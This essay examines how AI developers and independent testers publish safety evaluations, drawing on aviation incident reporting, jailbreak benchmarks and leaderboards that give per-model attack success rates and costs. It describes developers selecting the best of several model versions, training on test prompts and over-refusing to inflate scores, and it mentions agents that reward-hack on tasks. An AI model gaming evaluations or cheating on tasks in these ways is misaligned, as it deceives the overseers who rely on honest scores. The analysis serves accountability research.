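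The reports led to fixes. A pilot flying near Las Vegas on a moonless night received permission to descend to 3,500 feet, then learned from the controller that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. The pilot's report was the second of its kind, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes this case and gives several pieces of evidence that protecting people who report increases reporting.

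The number of aviation safety reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over from the FAA. Since the FAA's programme had also promised immunity and anonymity, the rise is mainly evidence that people care who receives their reports. The comparison isn't clean, because pilots' and controllers' organisations had opposed the FAA's programme but agreed to recommend NASA's.

In 1968, under an earlier programme, the FAA offered immunity to anyone who reported a near collision in the air, because it believed that fear of punishment was keeping people quiet. Eisenbraun writes that reports fell dramatically after the FAA withdrew the immunity, and that it then abandoned the programme. Accounts disagree about how well the programme had worked before that. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968), a notice extending the offer for another year, called the programme successful, while Finlayson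 and Ims describe pilots' response as "generally apathetic".

In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to end the immunity under the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Bond said the immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA completed 324. One airline had apparently handed out blank forms and told its pilots to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. After an outcry, the FAA kept the immunity but limited it to the person who filed the report. Previously, one report had protected everyone involved in an incident.

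The effect of that change is hard to determine. ASRS had received about 16,000 reports by March 1979, or roughly 5,500 a year, and about 16,000 more by early 1983, or roughly 4,200 a year. The rate fell by about a quarter, but controllers had been sending almost half of the reports, and in 1981 the government fired three-quarters of the controllers for going on strike. Narrower protection clearly didn't end the system, which now receives about 100,000 reports a year, according to Wiles in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

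Much of Eisenbraun's evidence comes from congressional testimony by pilots' and controllers' representatives, who wanted to keep the immunity. No study here compares accident rates with and without ASRS. Still, people sent ASRS thousands of accounts of their own mistakes, which they had little reason to send to the FAA, and about 70% of the early reports concerned human error. A public register of named pilots would probably not have received them.

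NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) discloses hazards while keeping names confidential. According to *ASRS*, NASA's own account of the system, it issued about 4,000 alerts in roughly its first 25 years and gives the reports, with names removed, to anyone who asks. NASA also warns that the reports aren't a representative sample, so they can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

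The FAA's separate count of near collisions shows what can happen when a regulator keeps the raw reports to itself. Reports rose after the strike, but the FAA often cited a falling count as a sign that flying was still safe. A consumer group used freedom-of-information law to obtain the original reports and found that many had never reached the database. Moore (1987) records in *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress, that the FAA raised its figure for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299 to 589.

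Even an accurate count of incidents is a poor measure of safety. Pilots reported 758 near collisions in 1985, yet that year had the second-lowest number of midair collisions in two decades. If an AI developer's published list of incidents doubles, its models may have become more dangerous, or its staff may have become more willing to report incidents. Readers who assume the models are more dangerous would punish the developer for honest reporting.

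### Testing, repair and reporting compared

| Rule | Testing | Repair | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering trials in advance | No sign of a fall in one publicly funded group; unknown for companies | Not measured | Far fewer positive main results, though other causes may have contributed |
| Legal deadline for trial results | Not measured | Not measured | 41% on time, 64% in all |
| Hygiene grades | Unaffected, as inspectors did it | Higher scores, but no reliable evidence of less illness | Nearly the same gain in scores whether display was compulsory or not |
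| Surgeons' report cards | Unaffected, as states collected the data | Better matching, but worse outcomes for the sickest | Scores partly reflected which patients surgeons accepted |
| Confidential aviation reports | No formal test involved | Individual hazards fixed; effect on accidents unknown | About ten times as many reports under NASA |

The first column is nearly empty because, in each case, somebody other than the party with something to hide made sure that there was a result. The FDA won't approve a drug without trials, county inspectors visit restaurants without needing the owner's consent, and a surgeon can't avoid finding out that a patient has died. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether a duty to publish would lead AI developers to test less. They are more useful for predicting what would happen if a government institute or an outside auditor ran the tests.

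Researchers corrected the mistaken conclusions about restaurants and surgeons by using health records that neither inspectors nor surgeons controlled. AI has no close equivalent, because nobody keeps a register of frauds or attacks in which someone used a jailbroken model, and victims usually don't know that a model was involved. If published vulnerability scores improved every year while the harm stayed the same, people could take a long time to notice.

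Confidential reporting is also harder to arrange for AI, because removing a name protects someone only if the report could have come from many others. Aviation has thousands of pilots, but there are only half a dozen leading AI developers, so an anonymous account of a failure in "a large model released in March" may identify the company. The ASRS approach would suit the developers' employees better than the companies themselves. A researcher who had skipped a test, or watched a colleague skip one, could tell an independent body that has no power to punish, and that body could then warn every developer about the hazard without revealing the source.

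## Counts of what AI developers publish when the choice is theirs

Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had the full set. Nobody outside the AI companies has a full set of their safety test results, so researchers can only compare what the companies have published with a list of models, or with a list of details a good model report would contain.

A result can be missing because the developer never ran the test, because it routinely keeps such results private, or because the score was bad. Suppose one developer tests four of its 100 models and publishes all four results, while another tests all 100 and publishes the four best. A count of published results would show 4% for both. A duty to publish would reveal 96 more results from the second developer but none from the first, which would need a duty to test its other models.

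### How many models have a published result

The lowest figure comes from China. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review, it found safety test results that it could match to a specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine of the 31 had results by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. For the other 13, the developer disclosed something about safety but no result that could be matched to a specific model.

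The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a release. Nine companies can't have launched 857 flagship models in under six years, so many of the 857 must be smaller versions or minor updates. A company that thoroughly tests its flagship, publishes the results and then releases nine small variants without separate results would score 10%. SemiAnalysis also counted only Chinese companies, so we can't tell from its figure whether they publish less than American ones.

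The AI Agent Index, by researchers from Cambridge, MIT and several other universities, covers 30 leading AI agents, which are products that use a model to carry out tasks such as booking travel or writing software. The researchers used public information and correspondence with the developers through the end of 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and that 23 had no data from third-party testing. Only four had a model report about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

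Many of the other developers pointed to safety work on the underlying language model, but that work doesn't cover what the agent does once it has tools, a memory and access to someone's accounts. Browser agents, which act with the least supervision, had the most safety-related information missing, at 64%, compared with 43% for chat agents.

These companies were mostly rich and wrote freely about what their agents could do, so a shortage of staff probably doesn't explain the gap. They may have had fewer established safety tests to choose from, or seen no commercial reason to publish.

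*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. It found that 498 had a model card and 376 (75%) had fields about safety. The researchers searched for safety-related keywords rather than test results, and the safety sections were often general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone had tested it. Most of the difference between 75% and 3.6% probably comes from what the researchers counted.

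The same study found that a model's number of downloads was almost unrelated to how much its developer wrote about safety and governance. If users treated silence as a bad sign, one might expect well-documented models to be more popular. Price and ability surely matter more to most users, so this is only weak evidence against unraveling, but it also gives no sign that users reward disclosure.

### How much the published reports contain

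*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 183 evaluation sources that appeared after release, mostly from outsiders. It covered seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, but not dangerous capabilities. A report scored 0 on a topic for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

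Developers' own reports averaged 0.72, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.62. These averages exaggerate the difference because Reuel and colleagues found the outside evaluations by searching for each topic. A developer that left out privacy got a zero, but a researcher who had never studied privacy didn't lower the outside average for it. The developers' average is still low, since a vague mention of each topic would have scored higher.

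Reuel and colleagues also found that developers' reporting had declined. For example, Meta's reports on its early Llama models gave detailed results on bias or environmental impact, but by Llama 4 it mentioned bias only vaguely. The average across all topics varies too much from quarter to quarter to show a steady trend. It was 0.69 in early 2024, 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.66 in the quarter after that. The decline is much clearer for environmental impact, where the average fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later.

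Reporting on dangerous capabilities may have gone the other way. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, though they didn't measure a trend. They found that 16 of the 23 STREAM criteria were met, at least in part, by one or more of three reports, but no write-up of a single test came close to that total. The fullest write-up in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 criteria at least in part, and the fullest in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met five of the 19 that applied. A typical report from that spring would presumably have met fewer criteria than these three.

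None of the three reports specified which results would have changed the developer's conclusion about how dangerous the model was. A developer can therefore decide what the scores mean after seeing them, much as the heart researchers could choose their main outcome before trials had to be registered.

Outside evaluators also leave information out of their reports. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested, 0.35 on the access and resources they had, and 0.15 on how they were chosen and paid. Seven of the 20 came from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, and all seven scored 0 on selection and payment. Readers of a third-party result therefore often can't tell how independent the evaluator was.

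The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement than on counting. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies across 37 indicators, and seven experts then gave grades from A to F. On risk assessment, which covers tests that companies have carried out, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. Meta got a D+, xAI got a D−, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

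The experts could grade only what was public or what companies had told the institute in a survey. A company that tests in private and ignores the survey would look much like one that doesn't test. The five companies that answered had the five highest overall grades. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more to give credit for, and taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators.

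A company can also be open about one subject and disclose little about another. Anthropic has the highest overall grade from the Future of Life Institute, but its reports averaged 0.51 on the social topics that Reuel and colleagues graded, below DeepSeek's 0.77 and Meta's 1.18. The two projects cover different years and topics, so their results don't contradict each other. But a ranking of developers by transparency depends a good deal on whether it gives more weight to topics like bioweapons or to topics like carbon emissions.

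The newest of these figures reflect legal pressure as well as voluntary choice. The Future of Life Institute observed that several companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in America and Europe approached.

### How an accurate report can mislead

A developer can give readers the wrong impression without publishing a false number, most simply by leaving out a test. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that one of its three top-graded companies had no human uplift trial in its latest round of risk assessment. Such a trial compares people with and without the model's help to see whether it makes them better at a dangerous task. Readers would probably notice the omission only if they compared the company's latest report with an earlier one or a competitor's.

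A developer can also publish a result but leave out what readers need to interpret it. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed a small improvement. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had answered a harder version of one test, but the comparison with them is still far more informative about danger than a comparison with earlier Gemini models.

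#### With and without safeguards

A dangerous-capability test is most informative on a version of the model without safeguards, because a refusal can hide what the model knows. A test with the safeguards on shows what an ordinary user would get. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies reported only one of these two kinds of test. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining the term, but none with the normal safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards.

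They then ran a small demonstration on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for them to answer. They rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
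|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Readers need both the knowledge scores and the compliance rates to compare the models' safety. o1 and GPT-4o had about the same knowledge scores, but GPT-4o was far more willing to help. o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had similar compliance rates, so they are roughly equally safe as long as their safeguards hold, but anyone who got past those safeguards would find o1 a much more knowledgeable assistant.

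These models are old now, and Bowen and colleagues describe the exercise as a proof of concept, not a formal evaluation. But the problem they describe isn't specific to those models, and it is worse for open-weight ones. In its assessment of the open-weight model GLM-5.2, CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, pointed out that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. A good score with safeguards on is therefore little evidence of what a determined attacker could do with an open-weight model. Bowen and colleagues' paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, recommends requiring companies to give approved government bodies results both with and without safeguards, and setting minimum standards for what companies tell the public.

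#### Vague wording and late publication

When Meta released Llama 3.1, it wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities", as Bowen and colleagues record. That may well have been true, but a small trial can miss a large effect. If a model doubled people's chance of completing a dangerous task from 30% to 60%, a trial with ten people in each group would usually fail to find a statistically significant difference, and its organisers could honestly write the same sentence. To judge such a statement, readers need to know how many people took part, what they had to do and how large an effect the trial could have missed.

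Publishing a report late can have much the same effect as not publishing one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an experimental version, with no model report. It published a short report in April, and the fuller one that Reed and colleagues studied came out on 27 June, when people had been using the model for three months. A count of model reports made today would include Gemini 2.5 Pro without showing the delay.

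A developer that promises a report with every release can also delay the report by calling the release a preview or an experiment. A count should therefore record both when people could first use the model and the date of the first result. SemiAnalysis recorded both and found that 3.6% of releases had a result, but only 1.1% had one by launch.

#### The best of several versions

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that a handful of companies could test several private versions of a model on the site and keep disappointing scores off the public ranking. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. This is evidence about capability rankings, not safety tests, because the votes reflect which answers people prefer. But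 a developer could select vulnerability scores in the same way, with the same effect on the published results.

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, each of which complies with exactly 15% of harmful requests, and tests each version on its own random set of 200 requests. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. The best of ten such scores is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations below the true rate, so a developer that publishes only its best score can expect to report about 11%. With 27 versions, it can expect to report about 10%. The published score is a real test result, but the model is no safer than the versions the developer discarded.

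In practice, some versions really will be safer than others, and a developer ought to release the safest. Suppose the true failure rates of the ten versions also vary around 15%, again with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The version with the best score will score about 9.5% on average, but its true failure rate will be about 12%. About half of the apparent improvement is real and the rest is luck. The developer was right to pick that version, but it should test it again on new requests and publish the new score instead of the one it used to pick it.

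Readers can't easily make this correction themselves, because they would need to know how many versions the developer tried. Model reports could include that number. Unlike a jailbreak or a list of test questions, it wouldn't help an attacker.

### Why results are missing

In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed people at for-profit and non-profit developers for about half an hour each. One interviewee said that companies leave out environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that bias wasn't a priority and that the company downplayed it in the current political climate. These are fairly direct admissions that some omissions are deliberate.

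Interviewees also gave reasons why some tests had never been run, including a lack of research staff and the time it takes to design an evaluation where no good one exists. One said that companies often run these evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. If that is typical, a duty to publish would on its own bring out fewer results than its supporters expect, because many of the tests haven't been run.

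Companies' reports had almost exactly the same average score as those of non-profit developers, which also suggests that companies are not silent mainly to protect their sales. If they were, non-profits would probably report more, because they have less to sell. However, one interviewee suggested that non-profits evaluate less because they have fewer resources, so the two groups may be silent for different reasons. The interviews were few and anonymous, and they concerned social impacts, so they don't show how often developers hide a bad result on bioweapons or jailbreaks.

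Firmer evidence that private results exist comes from CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. In July 2025 it released safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated nine of them medium risk, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. But CAICT didn't name the models behind most of its results. All three developers are among the nine companies that SemiAnalysis examined, so some of the 813 releases without a safety disclosure may be models that CAICT has tested.

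American developers also restrict outsiders from publishing some results. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators of GPT-5. Evaluators could publish independent tests of the released model without permission, but a confidentiality agreement required them to get OpenAI's approval before publishing their pre-release work. METR did publish its full report, but the terms let OpenAI block results that come early enough to affect a launch, and outsiders can't tell whether it has ever done so.

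These counts don't show how often unpublished results are bad. Finding out would require comparing a complete set of AI test results with the published ones, as Turner and colleagues did for antidepressants. Third-party evaluators could start with their own records. Suppose an evaluator has 60 vulnerability scores and developers allowed it to publish 20 of them. If the average attack success rate is 12% for both the published and unpublished scores, the developers were probably withholding results out of habit or caution. If it is 10% for the published scores and 25% for the unpublished ones, they were probably hiding the bad results. The evaluator could release the two averages without naming any company.

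An evaluator's records wouldn't include the tests that developers run themselves. *Evaluation Cards* proposes a tool that would continuously track what developers report in public, which would at least keep the counts up to date. But only a developer's internal records could show which of its own tests it didn't report.

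## Independent safety scores: published in full, by consent, or without names

An organisation that tests other companies' models has a complete list of its own results, unlike people who count model reports. It must decide how much of that list to publish and whether the developers get a say. The organisations behind the main AI safety scoreboards have made very different choices.

### Three rules at MLCommons

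MLCommons, the industry consortium, has tried three publication rules. Its AILuminate benchmark grades chat systems by how often they give unsafe answers to harmful requests in 12 categories, such as hate and weapons. The top grade, Excellent, requires that fewer than 0.1% of answers be unsafe. The other four grades compare the system with a reference built from small open-weight models that did well on the test, and Good means about as safe as that reference. If the reference gives unsafe answers 4% of the time, a system gets Very Good if its rate is below 2% and Poor if it is above 12%.

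According to *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* by MLCommons, the organization picked vendors of public interest for the first release, worked with them to choose the models, and let its sponsors choose whether to appear in the public results. Developers can also take a practice test that closely predicts the official grade. The practice test shows them how the judge marked each prompt, which helps them fix problems, whereas the official test gives them only the grades. They may use practice results internally but can't publish them under the MLCommons name. A developer that applies for the official test can therefore estimate its grade before committing.

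A few months after that release, MLCommons announced a benchmarking policy meant to give developers a practice test and advance notice while still covering as much of the market as possible. One of its AILuminate results pages, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists one system graded Very Good, from Mistral, and two graded Good, Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 Mini. The page also shows refusals, naming three more systems that qualified for inclusion, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, under the heading "Opt Out".

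This refusal is visible but ambiguous, because the heading covers both developers that prohibited benchmarking and developers that asked MLCommons to omit their results. A developer that prohibits all benchmarking may have no result to hide, while one that asks for an omission may have expected a bad grade. Unraveling depends on readers knowing that a result exists, so listing the two groups separately would make a refusal much more informative.

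MLCommons removed model names from the results of its first jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, published in October 2025. Of the 39 models it tested on text, 35 got a lower grade under attack. The results page lists them under labels such as "De-Identified System 11". MLCommons's policy is to remove names while a benchmark is still in development, and it had good reason to here because it considered its automated judge too error-prone for high-stakes decisions. But customers can't avoid System 11 without knowing what it is, so its developer is unlikely to lose sales over the result.

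Version 1.0, in October 2026, named all eight systems it tested, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and two of Google's Gemma models. Maple and colleagues say developers got 14 days' notice. Because the systems were open-weight, a developer could decline publication only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none of the licences or terms did. MLCommons left out closed models partly because their terms may forbid this kind of testing. Its strictest publication rule has so far applied only to developers with little power to refuse.

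#### What version 1.0 withholds

The main measure in the jailbreak benchmarks is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

In version 1.0, jailbreak attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers by an average of 7.57 percentage points. A smaller gap between the two rates doesn't always mean a safer model. If one model's unsafe answers rise from 2% to 12% and another's from 30% to 32%, the second has the smaller gap but is far more useful to an attacker. MLCommons therefore bases its jailbreak grades on the rate under attack and reports the gap next to them.

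For each named system, MLCommons published an overall grade and a Resilience Gap. It published results for each type of harm only as averages across all eight systems. For weapons of mass harm, for example, unsafe answers rose from 3.65% to 17.85%. A company choosing among the eight cannot tell from that average whether every system fails about 18% of the time, or two fail about 70% of the time and six almost never do.

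Maple and colleagues say they withheld the breakdown for the sake of accuracy. They agreed with a member organisation that results this sensitive should come with margins of error, but couldn't yet calculate them properly. The benchmark has only 24 plain requests for each type of harm. If a system gives one unsafe answer in 24 requests, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 20%, even if every answer is judged correctly. Maple and colleagues plan to publish more of the breakdown once they can include margins of error, but they expect to keep the weapons results as averages permanently, because the worst possible harm is catastrophic and a published result can't be withdrawn.

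### Scoreboards that don't need consent

FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026 with results for four leading closed models, identified by name. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks were "universal", meaning they worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It also estimates what it would cost an attacker with the same tools to find a universal jailbreak.

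| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | In 500 guided by experts | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

FAR.AI also published the breakdown by domain that MLCommons withholds. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists Grok 4.5 on cyberattacks as the cheapest entry, at $24. FAR.AI shared the full transcripts privately with the affected developers but did not publish them.

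The AI security company Gray Swan promises even more in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which states that its researchers run their tests on each new release and "publish every result". By early December 2026 it had reports on 78 models. On its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, a single attempt broke GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 of them for an even chance against Astra and about 12 against Neon. Gray Swan keeps the test items private.

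Even if every result is published, not every model has taken every test. Astra has 16 results on the tracker and Neon has eight. Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people compete to break models whose names they don't know. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that the new version launched in October offers $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan counts 147 models tested in these contests, nearly twice the number with reports. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as several versions of one model being counted separately, but readers can't tell from the totals alone whether anything is missing.

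On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index covering 56 models. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a score that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. The firm tests closed models through the developers' own services, including any filters, and runs open-weight models without filters. This fairly reflects what a determined attacker would face, but a business that runs an open-weight model behind its own filters would probably get better results than the index suggests.

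In China, Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that covers 15 developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* presents it as a way to track changes over time, which one-off evaluations don't do.

These scoreboards also offer a rough check on whether readers were right to be suspicious of the three developers listed as opting out of the AILuminate grades. xAI's Grok came last of four on FAR.AI's leaderboard, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest. These results fit the theory that opting out signals poor results, but they are weak evidence because the later models and tests were different, and anyone who looks through enough scoreboards will find a few where a given company did badly.

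### Who pays the testers

A scoreboard that developers don't control can still depend on their money. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, a sales page, offers developers tests before release and findings they can cite in their model reports. Gray Swan has published an independence policy, but the companies it ranks are also its potential customers. Its tracker also lists a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so it appears to score a product of its own.

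FAR.AI is a non-profit, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it tests unreleased models for many leading developers. It therefore needs to stay on reasonable terms with those developers. Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its index with NVIDIA and Microsoft, both of which make models, and with support from about two dozen other organisations, including Gray Swan.

Employees of AI companies help write MLCommons's tests. The version 1.0 paper has contributors from Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Microsoft, and two of the eight systems it tested are Google's. As safeguards, MLCommons cites its directors' legal duty to the organisation, its open process for defining tests, and its purchase of prompts from several outside vendors. It also believes that companies have little long-term incentive to cheat, which is optimistic, since a company may care a great deal about how it looks in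 the month it launches a product.

None of this is evidence that anyone has falsified a score. A tester that wanted to please a customer would have easier options than falsifying one, such as delaying a bad result or adding a test on which the customer does well. Using a fixed list of tests and a fixed publication date for every model would prevent most of these. MLCommons comes closest to this with version 1.0, for which it chose systems by their number of downloads.

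| Scoreboard | Can a developer keep a result out? | What readers see about each model |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate grades | Yes, but the results page may name the system | Grades overall and by type of harm |
| MLCommons jailbreak v0.5 | No need, as there are no names | Grades for numbered systems |
| MLCommons jailbreak v1.0 | Only if its licence or terms forbid benchmarking | Overall grade and Resilience Gap |
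| FAR.AI leaderboard | No sign of a right to refuse | Jailbreaks found and cost, by domain |
| Gray Swan tracker | No, by its stated rule | Every result, though models differ in which tests they got |
| Artificial Analysis index | No sign of a right to refuse | A combined score |

### How much one score can tell

Developers often object, with some justification, that these scores are too noisy to publish under a company's name. On a sample of answers that people had also marked, the judge in MLCommons's version 1.0 rated 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe.

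Those error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report at least 37.9% of answers as unsafe, even for a perfectly safe model, yet the benchmark's overall figure under attack was 18.65%. The judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark itself, probably because the sample contained more borderline answers. Its accuracy on the answers that determined the grades is therefore unknown. Maple and colleagues warn readers not to treat the percentages as precise. They think the grades are more reliable because the same judge evaluates every system, though they accept that it may be harsher on some systems than on others.

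A model's settings can affect its score even more than the choice of judge. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning, which makes the model work through a problem before answering, cut the success rate of multi-message attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by 44.83 percentage points. A scoreboard that lists the score for only one setting could mislead customers who use the other. Cisco wants developers to document such effects themselves.

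Noise in test results is a better reason to publish margins of error than to withhold names. In FAR.AI's tests, for example, chance could put the number of universal jailbreaks in 1,000 attempts anywhere from about 50 to 80 for Grok and from about 11 to 28 for Gemini. These ranges don't overlap, so the models' order is unlikely to be luck. Timm and colleagues also found that other ways of estimating the cost changed the dollar figures but not the ranking. Their method is less informative about the two strongest models, because a model with no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 attempts could still have a true rate of up to about four in 1,000, and FAR.AI tested only widely accessible kinds of attack.

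#### Tuning to the test and refusing too much

A precise score can also reward the wrong thing, for example when a developer has trained its model on the test questions. MLCommons has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden official ones in each language. It asks developers not to train on the public set but has no obvious way to stop them. Version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark took its plain requests from the public set and kept only the disguised versions secret. A developer that had trained on the public prompts would score better on the plain requests than it deserved, and perhaps worse on the Resilience Gap.

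FAR.AI expected developers to respond to published attacks in the same narrow way. Timm and colleagues adapted known jailbreaks instead of copying them, because developers block the exact wording of widely circulated ones.

A model can also get a good safety score by refusing almost everything. MLCommons admits that such a system could do well on AILuminate, but considers it an unlikely exception. Excessive refusal in milder forms is more plausible, and is one possible reason why three of the systems tested in version 1.0 scored better under attack than without it. Those systems may instead have failed to understand the disguised requests.

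Artificial Analysis discourages needless refusals by including harmless requests in its score. Suppose refusals of harmful requests count for two-thirds of the total and answers to harmless ones for a third. A model that refuses everything then scores 67, while one that gets 90% of each kind right scores 90. A heavy enough weight on refusals would again reward models for refusing too much. Four of the five tests in the index are also public, so developers can train on them. MLCommons hides more of its questions but does less to discourage needless refusals.

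### What happened to later models

FAR.AI hopes that public rankings will make developers compete on security, but nobody appears to have tested whether they do. Each of the scoreboard comparisons that look like evidence has another explanation.

MLCommons's average Resilience Gap fell from 19.81 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0, a year later. The drop is weak evidence that the benchmark led developers to improve their models, because version 1.0 used different models, requests, attacks and judges. It also included more large models, several of which did well. The three smaller systems in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 average. Version 0.5 hadn't named any models either, so it was unlikely to have put public pressure on developers to improve them.

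Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5, went through the same tests. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on the older model and none on the newer one. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as its predecessor or worse. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in mid-July and launched the leaderboard on 29 July, so the improvement came before the scores were public. Had FAR.AI published Grok 4.3's score before Grok 4.5 came out, the improvement would have looked like an effect of the public ranking. Developers evidently strengthen some safeguards for their own reasons, so any study of publication has to account for improvements that would have happened without it.

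Gray Swan's tracker has an even clearer case. Its "reward hacking" test measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs in a report dated 12 November 2026, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% in a report dated six days later. Google couldn't have trained a better model in six days in response to a bad score, so the gap reflects a difference between the two models.

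Some scores would improve by chance even if no developer changed anything. The model with the worst score usually scored that low partly because of bad luck, so its score will probably improve when the tester runs new requests. Journalists pay most attention to the model that came last, so the developers under the most public pressure are also the ones whose scores are most likely to improve by chance.

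Private reports also make it harder to tell why a developer fixed a flaw. FAR.AI sent developers their transcripts, and MLCommons gives them notice, so a developer might act because it learned about the flaw and not because its customers did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, write that labs listen to its findings but dispute their severity, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. This is one side's account, from people campaigning for stronger disclosure rules. If it is accurate, private notice alone often isn't enough to get flaws fixed, but that doesn't show that a public score would be.

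A tester could measure the effect of publication by randomising which results it publishes. For each model, it would measure failures on, say, ten types of harm, tell the developer all ten results in private, and publish five chosen at random. Six months later it would retest with new requests. If failures fell by six points on the published harms and by four on the others, publication would account for about two points of the drop. If failures on the unpublished harms rose, developers had probably moved effort to the harms whose results customers could see, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. MLCommons already collects results by type of harm and keeps most of them private, so to run this experiment it would mainly need more test requests for each type.

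### Whether scores help attackers

A ranking of safeguards also shows attackers which models are easiest to target. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, advises in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that reports on biological safety tests "should not draw undue attention to especially vulnerable models". FAR.AI's leaderboard draws such attention, and it also names the domain in which each model is weakest.

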